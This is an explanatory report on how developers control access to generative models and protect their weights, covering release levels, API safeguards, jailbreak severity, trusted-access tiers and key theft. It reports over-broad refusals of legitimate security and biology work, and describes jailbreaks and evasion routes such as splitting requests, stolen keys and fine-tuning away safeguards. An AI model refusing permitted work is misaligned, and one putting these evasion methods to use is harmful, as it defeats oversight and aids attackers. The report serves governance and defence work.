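# Controlling access to generative models and protecting their weights

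## What does it mean to control a deployed generative model?

A generative model is software that produces text, images, computer code or other material in response to a request. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and let customers use them over the internet. Others publish the model itself, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. A developer that keeps its model can still decide, after launch, who uses it and for what, and can switch it off, but a developer that publishes its model gives up those decisions permanently. To stay in control, a developer has to police who sends requests to the model and guard the model itself against theft. Both tasks are necessary because the results of training are stored as numbers, which are easy to copy.

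### Weights, training and inference

Today's generative models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. In *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Brammer (2023) compares the network to a board of knobs wired together. Training turns the knobs, and the finished model is a record of their final settings. Meta's published model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up 810 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary consumer hard drive.

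Producing a model's weights is much harder than copying them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of the research, developers first pre-train a network by exposing it to billions or trillions of examples, which occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. They then refine the result, largely by fine-tuning, which is further training on selected material that changes the weights and so the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning can make a model better at reading radiological images, and developers also use it to make a model decline dangerous requests. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone with a storage device and some time on a network can make an exact copy without paying for any of the training.

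Inference is the running of a trained model. The request enters as numbers, passes through the layers and comes out as an answer, while the weights stay unchanged. With a hosted model, inference happens on the provider's machines, so the weights never leave the provider and the customer sees only the result. Ordinary users reach such a model through an app, and programmers through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights and run inference on their own hardware.

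Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that people often call open-weight models "open source", but most come without their training data or training code. The framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open models.

Customers rarely use a model on its own. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. These systems often include safety classifiers, which are smaller models that check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. The classifiers run alongside the main model and are not part of its weights, so someone who obtains only those weights gets the model without the classifiers.

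### Four powers

Those responsible for a model control it to the extent that they can do four things:

1. choose who uses the model;
2. limit what those people use it for;
3. prevent anyone else from altering it;
4. withdraw it, from one customer or from everybody.

Providers choose their users through accounts, age limits and regional blocks. Limits on use begin as a written policy, but a policy does little unless the provider can see what its customers are doing, so controlling use includes monitoring. Control over alteration matters because fine-tuning can undo earlier training. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on even harmless, commonly used datasets weakened a model's safeguards. Withdrawal includes cutting off an abuser, retiring a dangerous model and, more routinely, replacing a faulty version with a repaired one.

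A developer can hold one of these powers and lack another. When a customer jailbreaks a model, prompting it to do what its safeguards should block, the provider may know who the customer is and close the account the same day, but the model has already given the forbidden answer. Some providers also sell fine-tuning through their APIs, and *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) reports that this can override guardrails even in models whose weights stay closed. The provider has then let a customer alter a copy of the model, but it still hosts that copy and can delete it.

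The literature has no settled name for this set of powers. Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, introduced the phrase "structured access" for the practice of offering a model's capabilities only through a controlled interface. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes its purpose as letting the developer enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access. Tse and colleagues write of "control levers" and give much the same examples. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, say that the whole field lacks adequate concepts. Solaiman and colleagues use the word "controllability" for the control that a *user* gains by running a model locally. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines, for example, keeps its patients' data in the building and knows that nobody will swap the model for another version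 overnight, because the developer no longer controls it.

In AI safety, "control" can also refer to whether a model itself pursues the goals that people intend. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024), a catalogue for the drafters of technical standards, uses the word both for a developer's loss of control over a leaked model and for the problem of a model at odds with human intent. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, a model that behaves as intended can still be leaked.

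Researchers disagree about whether wider access makes the second problem worse, and neither side currently has much evidence. Tse and colleagues leave the problem out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The experts Brammer convened judged that the risk of a model acting without human verification rises from low to high as access widens, but Brammer concedes that no known study supports this rating.

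### From fully closed to fully open

Developers can release some components of a model and withhold others, so Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, call the division into open and closed models, often made in public debate, a false dichotomy. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, had earlier proposed six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and Brammer drew on that work to propose seven. The table sets Brammer's levels against the four powers. Brammer grades risks, not powers, so the judgments in the last four columns are inferences from the descriptions of each level.

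| Level | What outsiders receive | Choose users | Limit uses | Prevent alteration | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Fully closed | Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1. Paper publication | A technical description | Yes | Yes | Yes | The model, yes; the published knowledge, no |
| 2. Query API | Answers only | Yes | Mostly; some jailbreaks succeed | Yes, unless the provider sells fine-tuning | Yes |
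| 3. Modular API | Answers and some insight into components or training | Yes | Mostly | Yes, with more risk of reverse engineering | Yes |
| 4. Gated download | Model files, after registration or an application | Only at the first download | Only by contract | No | Only future downloads |
| 5. Non-gated download | Some components, usually with the weights, for anyone | No | No | No | No |
| 6. Fully open | Every component | No | No | No | No |

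DeepMind's Gopher, a language model that outsiders could not use when Brammer wrote, is an example of Level 0. Publishing a paper about a model does not give anyone access to it, but can help others build a similar one. The paper most helps readers who are skilled enough to apply it but would not have discovered its contents on their own.

At Level 2, the provider can filter requests and hinder automated scraping by capping how many a customer sends in a given period. Level 3 is mainly for researchers, who need to see more than the model's answers. The provider logs what researchers do, but they may still learn enough about the model's components to make reverse engineering easier.

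The provider loses much of its control between Levels 3 and 4, when the model's files leave its servers. Gating, which requires people to register or apply before downloading, gives the developer some idea of who has the model and commits recipients to terms of use, but the developer can't control what they do next. In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a forerunner of Llama 3.1, to researchers case by case. A week after Meta began taking requests, the weights were circulating online.

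Levels 5 and 6 look the same in terms of control, but a fully open model also comes with its training data and code, so outsiders can learn more from it.

Brammer's ratings for "compliance failure", the risk that users ignore the rules attached to a model, show the same step. They are low for Levels 0 to 3, medium for gated downloads, medium-high for non-gated downloads and high for fully open models. These ratings are a working group's judgements, not measurements. Not every risk falls as control increases. The group rated the risk that a model entrenches social bias as high for a query API, where one company's choices reach millions of people who cannot inspect them, but only medium for a fully open model.

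Brammer acknowledges that this kind of ladder simplifies. Kembery and colleagues warn that a single spectrum can suggest that a model's uses grow in step with access to it, when different components may support quite different uses. They would instead ask which aspect of a model, such as its weights or training data, a developer shares, with which group, and with what permissions. One model can then occupy several rungs at once. A company might offer the public a chat window, let business customers fine-tune the model, and give the weights to an outside laboratory for testing. The company's control of the weights would then be no stronger than the laboratory's. Gipiškis and colleagues note that with more recipients, a leak becomes more likely and it becomes harder to find out who was responsible.

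The ladder also doesn't show how access can change over time. In February 2019, OpenAI published a small version of its language model GPT-2, with 124 million parameters (another word for weights). It followed this with larger versions, reaching the full 1.5 billion by November, which gave researchers nine months to look for harmful uses. Gipiškis and colleagues describe a more cautious staged release, in which the developer first offers an API to trusted partners and publishes the weights only once it is confident that they pose little risk. The developer can still withdraw all access until it publishes the weights.

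### Releasing a model and making it usable

Someone who is allowed to download a model may still be unable to run it. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release (whether a component is available) from access (whether people can use it). They divide access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (skills and interfaces) and utility (for instance, whether the model works in the user's language).

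The clearest figures are for hardware. To answer requests at a reasonable speed, a computer has to hold the model's weights in the memory of its graphics processors, the chips that do the calculation. An Nvidia H100, a processor that many data centres use, has 80 gigabytes of memory and cost about $25,000 in 2025, according to Solaiman and colleagues. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes, so they need eleven H100s. Long inputs take up another 123 gigabytes of working memory, which raises the number to twelve, at about $300,000 before the cost of servers. Rounding each weight to 8 bits halves the file, so eight processors are enough, at about $200,000. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, needs eight of the larger H200 processors, at about $256,000. Full fine-tuning of the Llama model takes even more memory, 3.25 terabytes.

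Sums like these keep out casual users. Tse and colleagues conclude that, for now, misuse of the largest open-weight models is mainly limited to well-resourced actors. But cost is a weak substitute for control. Anyone can rent processors by the hour from a cloud company instead of buying them, and smaller models need far less computing power. Solaiman and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's reasoning model that runs on a personal computer. Most importantly, the developer does not set the cost of running the model and cannot raise it when something goes wrong. High costs also exclude people regardless of their purposes, so they may shut out a university department but not a well-funded criminal group.

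A hosted model can even reach more people than a published one if it is easier to use. A good chat window makes a hosted model available to people who could never set up a server, including malicious users, while a published model with poor documentation may reach very few. Unlike the publisher, the hosting company has the means to notice abuse and stop it.

### How developers lose control

The mildest loss of control occurs when an admitted customer misuses the model, either by jailbreaking it or by lying about the purpose of the work. The provider can still block the account. The loss is similarly mild when someone gets in without permission, for example with a stolen API key (the secret code that identifies a customer's software), because the provider can cancel the key once it notices. Harm may have happened in the meantime, but the weights have not been taken, and the provider can still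 use all four powers on the next request.

Copying a model through its outputs is harder to remedy. A competitor can collect a model's answers in bulk and train another model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. The competitor then controls the imitation and whatever abilities it has learned, even though the owner still controls the original.

An intruder or an employee may steal the weights themselves, and a trusted recipient may pass them on without permission. The defences needed depend on the thief, so RAND, an American research institute, grades weight security by the attackers it can withstand, from amateurs to the best-resourced states. A thief who keeps the theft secret is in one respect the worst case, because the developer still believes that it controls every copy. Gipiškis and colleagues add that stolen weights also endanger the hosted version, since an attacker can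 use them to search at leisure for inputs that fool the model or for confidential material from its training data.

Deliberately releasing the weights is the remaining way for a developer to lose control of a model, and the only one it chooses. The developer may have good reasons, such as letting outside researchers examine the model and small firms build on it, but it also accepts that strangers can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. Theft followed by publication has the same result without the developer's consent.

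Gipiškis and colleagues list as a separate source of risk that nobody can decommission a model whose weights are public, because the developer no longer controls the model or its use. Their entry reports no experiment, but it hardly needs one, since a developer has no connection to a file on someone else's disk and so cannot switch it off. Faults are also harder to repair. A host can correct a fault for all its users at once, but Tse and colleagues observe that a corrected open-weight model helps only those who choose to install it. The websites that distribute weights can take them down, which makes a model harder to find, but every existing copy still works. For governments, this means that a bad decision to publish in one country creates risks in all countries for an indefinite time, as Kembery and colleagues point out.

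A developer's control over one model also doesn't extend to competing models. Gipiškis and colleagues note that malicious users can switch to an equally capable model if even one competitor publishes it without restrictions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best proprietary ones by only several months. If that gap persists, restricting a leading model keeps its abilities from becoming widely available for about that long.

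## How does an API restrict who uses a model and for what?

Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can check the customer, inspect the request and the answer, and keep a record of both. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) sets out the theory behind this arrangement. A file of weights is both information that people can read, copy and share, and a tool that they can use on a suitable computer. Publishing the file gives away both, while an API lets customers use the tool but withholds the information they would need to rebuild it.

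Withholding part of a published model does not give developers the control over its uses that an API does. Microsoft researchers released the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. Shevlane points out that users could do nothing with the model until they found a substitute for the missing code online, after which they could use it for anything. Publishing more or less information about the model could not have limited them to harmless uses.

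Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who uses the model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop customers from escaping the use controls by altering the model or building their own version. Some use controls are part of the software and others are procedures. For example, a developer that doesn't want its language model to diagnose patients could remove medical material from the training data, but this would make the model worse for everybody. It could instead turn away customers who plan to use the model for diagnosis.

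Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered through an API. OpenAI considered some proposed uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and forbade others, such as spam. It judged some uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. It could also change these rules later.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks a hosted model to find security flaws in some software. This is a hard case because a defender could use the list of flaws to repair the software, and an attacker could use it to break in. Services can apply up to nine controls to the request, though they differ in which ones they use and in what order.

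**Account and identity.** An account ties requests to one customer, whose access the provider can then limit or end. Opening an ordinary account may take little more than an email address and a payment card, but providers ask for more before they allow sensitive work. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists identity verification, account security and legal attestations among the conditions of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity customers. Identity checks deter people who don't want to be traced. They can't reveal what a verified customer intends to do, or whether the customer has permission to test a particular piece of software. To establish permission, the provider largely relies on the customer's word.

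**Region.** Providers can refuse customers from certain countries, usually by checking their internet address and billing details. These indicate where a connection or payment comes from but reveal little about the person. In June 2026, a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from two models made by Anthropic, the American developer of Claude. The company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

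A rate limit, which caps the number of requests from an account, hinders spammers and others who need answers in bulk, but it doesn't stop someone who needs a single harmful answer. A customer can also get around the limit by spreading requests across many accounts.

A safety classifier estimates whether a request belongs to a forbidden category and can stop it before the main model runs. Its only evidence is the customer's words, and an attacker may describe the work as defence. According to NeuralTrust, a security vendor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models have a two-stage monitor in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity or biology, and a slower model, trained to reason about the policy, decides whether to block the response.

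Training the main model to decline harmful requests can restrict its use even without other safeguards. On OpenAI's internal test of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits (code that uses flaws to break into a system), GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with all safeguards on and 2.0% in a tier of Daybreak that removes the system-level safeguards around the model. The model itself therefore declined nearly everything on this test. However, OpenAI mentions no jailbreak attempts, so the figures don't show how well these refusals withstand jailbreaks.

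An API provider can run a classifier on the model's output to catch a harmful answer to a request that looked innocent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that read the model's internal activations, the numbers passed between its layers, while it is generating an answer. They can interrupt an unsafe answer before the customer receives all of it. Checking one answer at a time can still miss an attack that the customer has split into harmless-looking parts.

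**Logging.** Logs block nothing, but without them nobody can investigate afterwards. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days.

Automated systems, and sometimes staff, later search the logs for patterns across conversations. They can find an attack that the earlier checks missed because it was split across conversations, but only after the customer has received the answers.

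**Ban.** Closing an account ends a customer's access until they find another way in, which is easier where opening an account requires little proof of identity. A provider can also restrict an account without closing it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time of release, the company trained the model to support stricter limits for users flagged as potentially high risk. For these users, the model refuses a broader range of requests that could serve good or bad ends.

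### Why most flags are false

Classifiers miss some harmful requests and flag some harmless ones. Because harmful requests are rare, even a very accurate classifier flags more harmless requests than harmful ones.

A service might receive 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. If its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags 99 harmful requests and 99,999 harmless ones. Only about one in 1,000 flags is correct, because there are about 100,000 times as many harmless requests as harmful ones.

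A provider that closed an account at every flag would penalize about 1,000 harmless requests for each harmful one. Having a person review every flag is also impractical, because at two minutes each, it would take more than 3,300 hours, or over 400 working days, to find 99 harmful requests. A single flag therefore justifies only a mild, reversible response, such as withholding one answer.

Providers can also send flagged requests to a second, more careful classifier. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it flags 98 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones, so about one flag in eleven is right. In practice the gain is smaller, because the two classifiers will often flag the same harmless requests. The second classifier sees only 1% of the traffic, so even if it costs 50 times as much per request as the first, it adds only half of the first classifier's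 cost to the total.

The provider also chooses a threshold, the score above which a request counts as harmful. Raising it reduces false flags but lets more harmful requests through. The table compares the original setting with a higher threshold and with the two-stage check. The error rates are invented for illustration.

| Setting | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | Flags that are right |
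|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 99 | 1 | 99,999 | 1 in 1,011 |
| Higher threshold: catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 10,000 | 1 in 112 |
| Two stages, each with the first setting | 98 | 2 | 1,000 | 1 in 11 |

Moving from the first row to the second avoids blocking about 90,000 harmless requests but lets nine more harmful ones through. The move is worthwhile only if missing a harmful request does less than 10,000 times the damage of blocking a harmless one. That is easily true for spam but not for a working attack on a power grid, so a provider has reason to set different thresholds for different subjects.

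Published base rates suggest the example is realistic, at least in order of magnitude. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the model write new final answers to past ChatGPT conversations and graded them automatically. From the results, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would violate its harassment policy. At the error rates in the example, about one flag in 118 would be correct. The forecast covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it counts answers that violate the policy, not requests. Requests for help with a serious attack are presumably much rarer than harassment.

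Several flags on an account are stronger evidence of misuse than one, so a provider might review accounts with five or more. At a 1% error rate, a customer who sends 100 harmless requests should expect one false flag, and only about one such customer in 300 would get five or more if the errors were independent. The errors are correlated, however, because someone who tests software security for a living routinely sends requests that resemble an attacker's. The accounts with the most flags will therefore include many defenders.

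### Safety margins and the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful. It calls these requests the "safety margin". Its cybersecurity classifiers also block clearly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as one to find vulnerabilities, so only requests that look clearly safe get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger than ever before for Claude Fable 5, which it launched on June 9, 2026.

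The margin also gives some protection when a jailbreak works. Anthropic distinguishes three cases:

- A minor jailbreak gets a blocked request through, but only one in the safety margin or, sometimes, the ambiguous zone. The answer is unlikely to help an attacker much.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour. Anthropic usually rates these as low to moderate in severity, because the attacker can do little else with them.
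- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours with the same method, and is the most serious.

Companies and governments have no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic is developing one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and has proposed four criteria. *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, allow. *Breadth* is the number of different offensive tasks it works for. *Ease of weaponization* is how easily the jailbreak can be turned into an attack, so one that works on the first try scores higher than one that needs skilled prompting and many retries. *Discoverability* is high if the method is already public and low if finding it takes specialist knowledge.

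The case that prompted the proposal shows how the first criterion works. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The capability gain was therefore close to zero, and Anthropic classed the jailbreak as minor. The US government had responded to the same finding with the June export-control order.

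Anthropic has not explained how to combine the proposal's four scores. A universal jailbreak known only to a skilled and secretive group would score low on discoverability, even though a government may fear that group most. Scores for capability gain will also fall whenever a competitor releases a stronger model with weaker safeguards. The lower score makes sense for a company deciding which vulnerability to patch first, but it does not mean the public is in less danger.

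### How well do the safeguards work?

The most detailed recent results are for Fable 5. Nearly all come from Anthropic or from testers whose findings Anthropic reports, and the testers tried harder to beat the safeguards in some tests than in others.

In the easiest test, Anthropic gave the model offensive cybersecurity tasks without trying to evade the classifiers, and the model made no progress on them. An outside partner then sent single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of the requests. Developers are most likely to have prepared for public techniques, so this result mainly applies to casual attackers.

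In another test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short offensive task and could restart or rewind whenever the safeguards blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models, but most of the tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak of its live system on more realistic tasks. It also paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief initial testing period.

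A bounty that finds no universal jailbreak shows that one is hard to find with the effort spent so far, but the experts' partial success in a short time matters because it suggests that more effort might produce one. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model fully immune to jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and difficult enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

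After the Amazon finding, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure resistance to other techniques. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic does not state how many more.

The best available figure on false refusals is indirect. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure counts correct and false interventions together, and a session can contain many requests, so it is not a false-positive rate. But if harmful use is anywhere near as rare as in the example above, almost all interrupted sessions belonged to legitimate users. OpenAI reports that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more "potentially harmful activity" than those of earlier models. How much of an improvement this is depends on how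 much of that activity was actually harmful, which is unknown.

Both companies reduce the harm from false flags by offering a weaker model. Fable 5 reroutes flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and notifies the user, while OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, retry a request on a less capable model. This is sensible because most flags are false. A legitimate user gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none, and an attacker does not get the strongest model's help.

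Less is public about how much extra computing misuse classifiers need. Neither Anthropic's launch announcement nor OpenAI's overview of Astra gives a figure. OpenAI does mention a "significant compute cost" for a separate system that monitors whether Astra itself misbehaves while using tools. Testing also takes a lot of computing. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's automated searches for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years.

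Safeguards do not necessarily improve with each new model. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the successors to GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, resisted jailbreaks less well than it did in early tests, and OpenAI adjusted the refusal limits in response.

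### Trusted access

Safeguards that are equally strict for every customer either block defenders or let attackers get help. Providers therefore sort customers into tiers and relax the safeguards for those they have vetted.

Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 is available to the general public and has classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model through its answers. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. It went first to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that Anthropic started in April 2026 for selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure. Anthropic also planned a tier for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. Access to a capability therefore depends on both the customer's field and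 how much Anthropic trusts the customer.

OpenAI began with similar tiers of access. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the three tiers with two requests. The first was for code demonstrating a published flaw in React, a widely used web programming library. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declined, but the version for vetted defenders wrote the code. The second was to try that code on a live computer. The version for vetted defenders declined, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model in limited preview, carried it out.

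In August 2026, OpenAI reorganized the scheme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced work such as exploit development. Blue initially removed the safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol but left its trained refusals, so the completion rate on advanced requests rose only from 1.5% to 2.0%. For Red, OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less, and it completed 95.0% of the same requests. The older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained of persistent refusals. These percentages measure how often a model complies with requests, not the quality of its work.

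GPT-6 Astra came out in stages. OpenAI classed it as the first of its models to reach "Critical" cybersecurity capability, meaning that with suitable tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI planned to open its advanced cybersecurity work first to a group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue. General users got the model in September with those capabilities restricted. The current rules, which OpenAI sets out on its help page for Daybreak, are stricter for newer models:

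| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
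| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the last of these models in November 2026 and described it as trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. Before using it through the API, an organization must add its outgoing internet addresses to an approved list. Even after approval for any tier, the safeguards are not relaxed until an administrator enables this for particular users or projects. Customers may not resell their access or build it into products for others. These rules limit the damage if someone steals an employee's login, and they make it easier to trace misuse to one team.

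A trusted tier concentrates both benefit and risk in a small group of users. The provider knows them better than ordinary users, but each can do more harm. Their work looks like an attack even when it is legitimate, so the provider has to monitor them with looser filters than it applies to the public. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk, and since September 2026 it has required every individual Daybreak account to use a hardware security key, a small physical device that confirms a login.

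### Who bears the cost

Much of the burden of these restrictions falls on defenders who have not passed the vetting. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. The GPT-6.2 models have made it harder to balance preventing misuse against helping defenders. In an internal OpenAI test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra managed to run code of its own choosing in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Because of such results, OpenAI tightened the default restrictions, which apply to defenders without Red approval. It concedes that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for cybersecurity work that its rules allow.

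Some security researchers argue that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage because attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays this complaint from a TechCrunch report. The strength of the argument depends on how capable the open-weight models are compared with the restricted ones. If they are nearly as good, the restriction mostly hinders people who obey it. If they are several months behind, the restriction gives defenders with access time to fix software before attackers have comparable models, but defenders without access benefit only if someone else makes the fixes.

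Biologists have faced even broader blocks. Anthropic was unsure that blocking a narrow set of bioweapons questions was enough, so at launch it diverted most biology and chemistry requests from Fable 5 to the weaker Opus 4.8. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of affected biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users had found the first release too restrictive even before the new classifier began flagging ordinary programming more often.

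Customers also lose some privacy. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule covers business customers, including those who use its most capable models through another company's cloud. Anthropic promises to log every time a person looks at the data, to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train models on it. But a law firm or hospital may be unable to let an outside company keep its clients' or patients' details for a month.

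OpenAI is trying to avoid this choice. It keeps no requests or answers from eligible API customers after processing, but its existing checks for these customers look at each interaction separately, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Some serious misuse becomes visible only across several interactions. In August 2026 the company previewed Private Safety Processing, which is meant to find such patterns while still retaining no customer data. The system sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Such a signal might be enough to restrict an account. Because false flags are so common, many customers who disputed a restriction would be right, but a human reviewer would have much less evidence to judge by than a full log provides.

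People who lack accepted identity documents, or who have good reason to stay anonymous, lose access altogether. Daybreak also excludes anyone under 18. Individuals may apply for Blue but ordinarily not for Red, which is open only to approved organizations. An independent researcher with an excellent record may therefore have less access than a junior employee of an approved company. OpenAI has offered selected maintainers of important open-source projects conditional access to its security tools, which helps some people who don't belong to a company.

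The same company usually writes the rules, judges the applications and sells the product. Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access centralizes power in this way. He replied that publishing a model lets people use it as they like but gives them no say over how others use it, and that governments or independent bodies could take over decisions about access. He also doubted that open access would mainly benefit the weak, since handcuffs are widely available but the power to arrest people has stayed with the police. Open release is therefore not the only remedy for concentrated power, but an outside body can't help applicants until one is set up. For now, an applicant OpenAI rejects for Daybreak has to persuade OpenAI or go to another provider.

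## How do people without permission get access to hosted models?

People whom a provider would turn away can still reach its models through someone else's access. They usually steal a paying customer's key, find a server that its owner left open to the internet, or buy access from a reseller who runs fraudulent accounts. The provider can cut them off, but only after it notices that the requests aren't coming from the customer in its records.

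Such theft is commonly called "LLMjacking", from the abbreviation for large language model. The security company Sysdig says it coined the term in May 2024, according to IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* found that some thieves wanted free use, while others sold access to people whom a provider had banned or to buyers in sanctioned countries. Stolen access therefore lets some people get around bans and regional blocks.

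### Stolen keys and accounts

The provider can check that an API key is valid but not who is using it, so it trusts someone with a stolen key as much as it trusts the customer. It treats the thief's requests as ordinary use and bills the customer for them, as Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026) explains.

Thieves find some keys in code that programmers have posted publicly. More often they steal a broader cloud credential, which can open other parts of a company's cloud account as well as its AI models. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026) reports findings from Google and its incident-response business, Mandiant, which dealt with several such thefts in 2026. Some of the thefts cost victims more than $100,000 in a day. In the costliest case, a thief made over 500,000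 requests in less than eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million.

The thief in that case was supplying Jet Night, a service that sells unlimited access to leading models for about $60 a month. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Jet Night would need to sell roughly 16,000 monthly subscriptions to cover that one bill, and Google believes the service can make a profit only by using stolen keys.

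Identity checks don't stop someone from using a stolen key, because the real customer passed them. The provider's safety classifiers can still block a harmful request, but a ban locks out the victim, while the thief moves on to another key. Revoking a stolen key ends access through that key. Jet Night has announced several outages to its subscribers, which Google attributes to victims discovering the theft and cancelling their keys.

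### Model servers left open to the internet

Many companies run a server through which employees and software reach AI models. Two popular programs for this are Ollama, which runs models on the company's own hardware, and LiteLLM, a gateway that can pass requests to commercial providers. According to Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026), Ollama requires no password by default, and LiteLLM requires one only if an administrator turns the check on. Early in 2026, the security firms SentinelLABS and Censys found 175,000 Ollama servers in 130 countries that anyone could reach. About half could carry out automated actions as well as generate text.

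A stranger who uses an open Ollama server takes the owner's computing power and electricity. If the model runs entirely on that server, no outside provider sees the requests, so no provider can block them or close an account. An open gateway gives strangers access to a hosted model. The provider's classifiers still check the requests, but they arrive under the gateway owner's key, and the provider bills the owner. Both the server and the gateway lack a login requirement, which the model's developer usually can't add for the owner.

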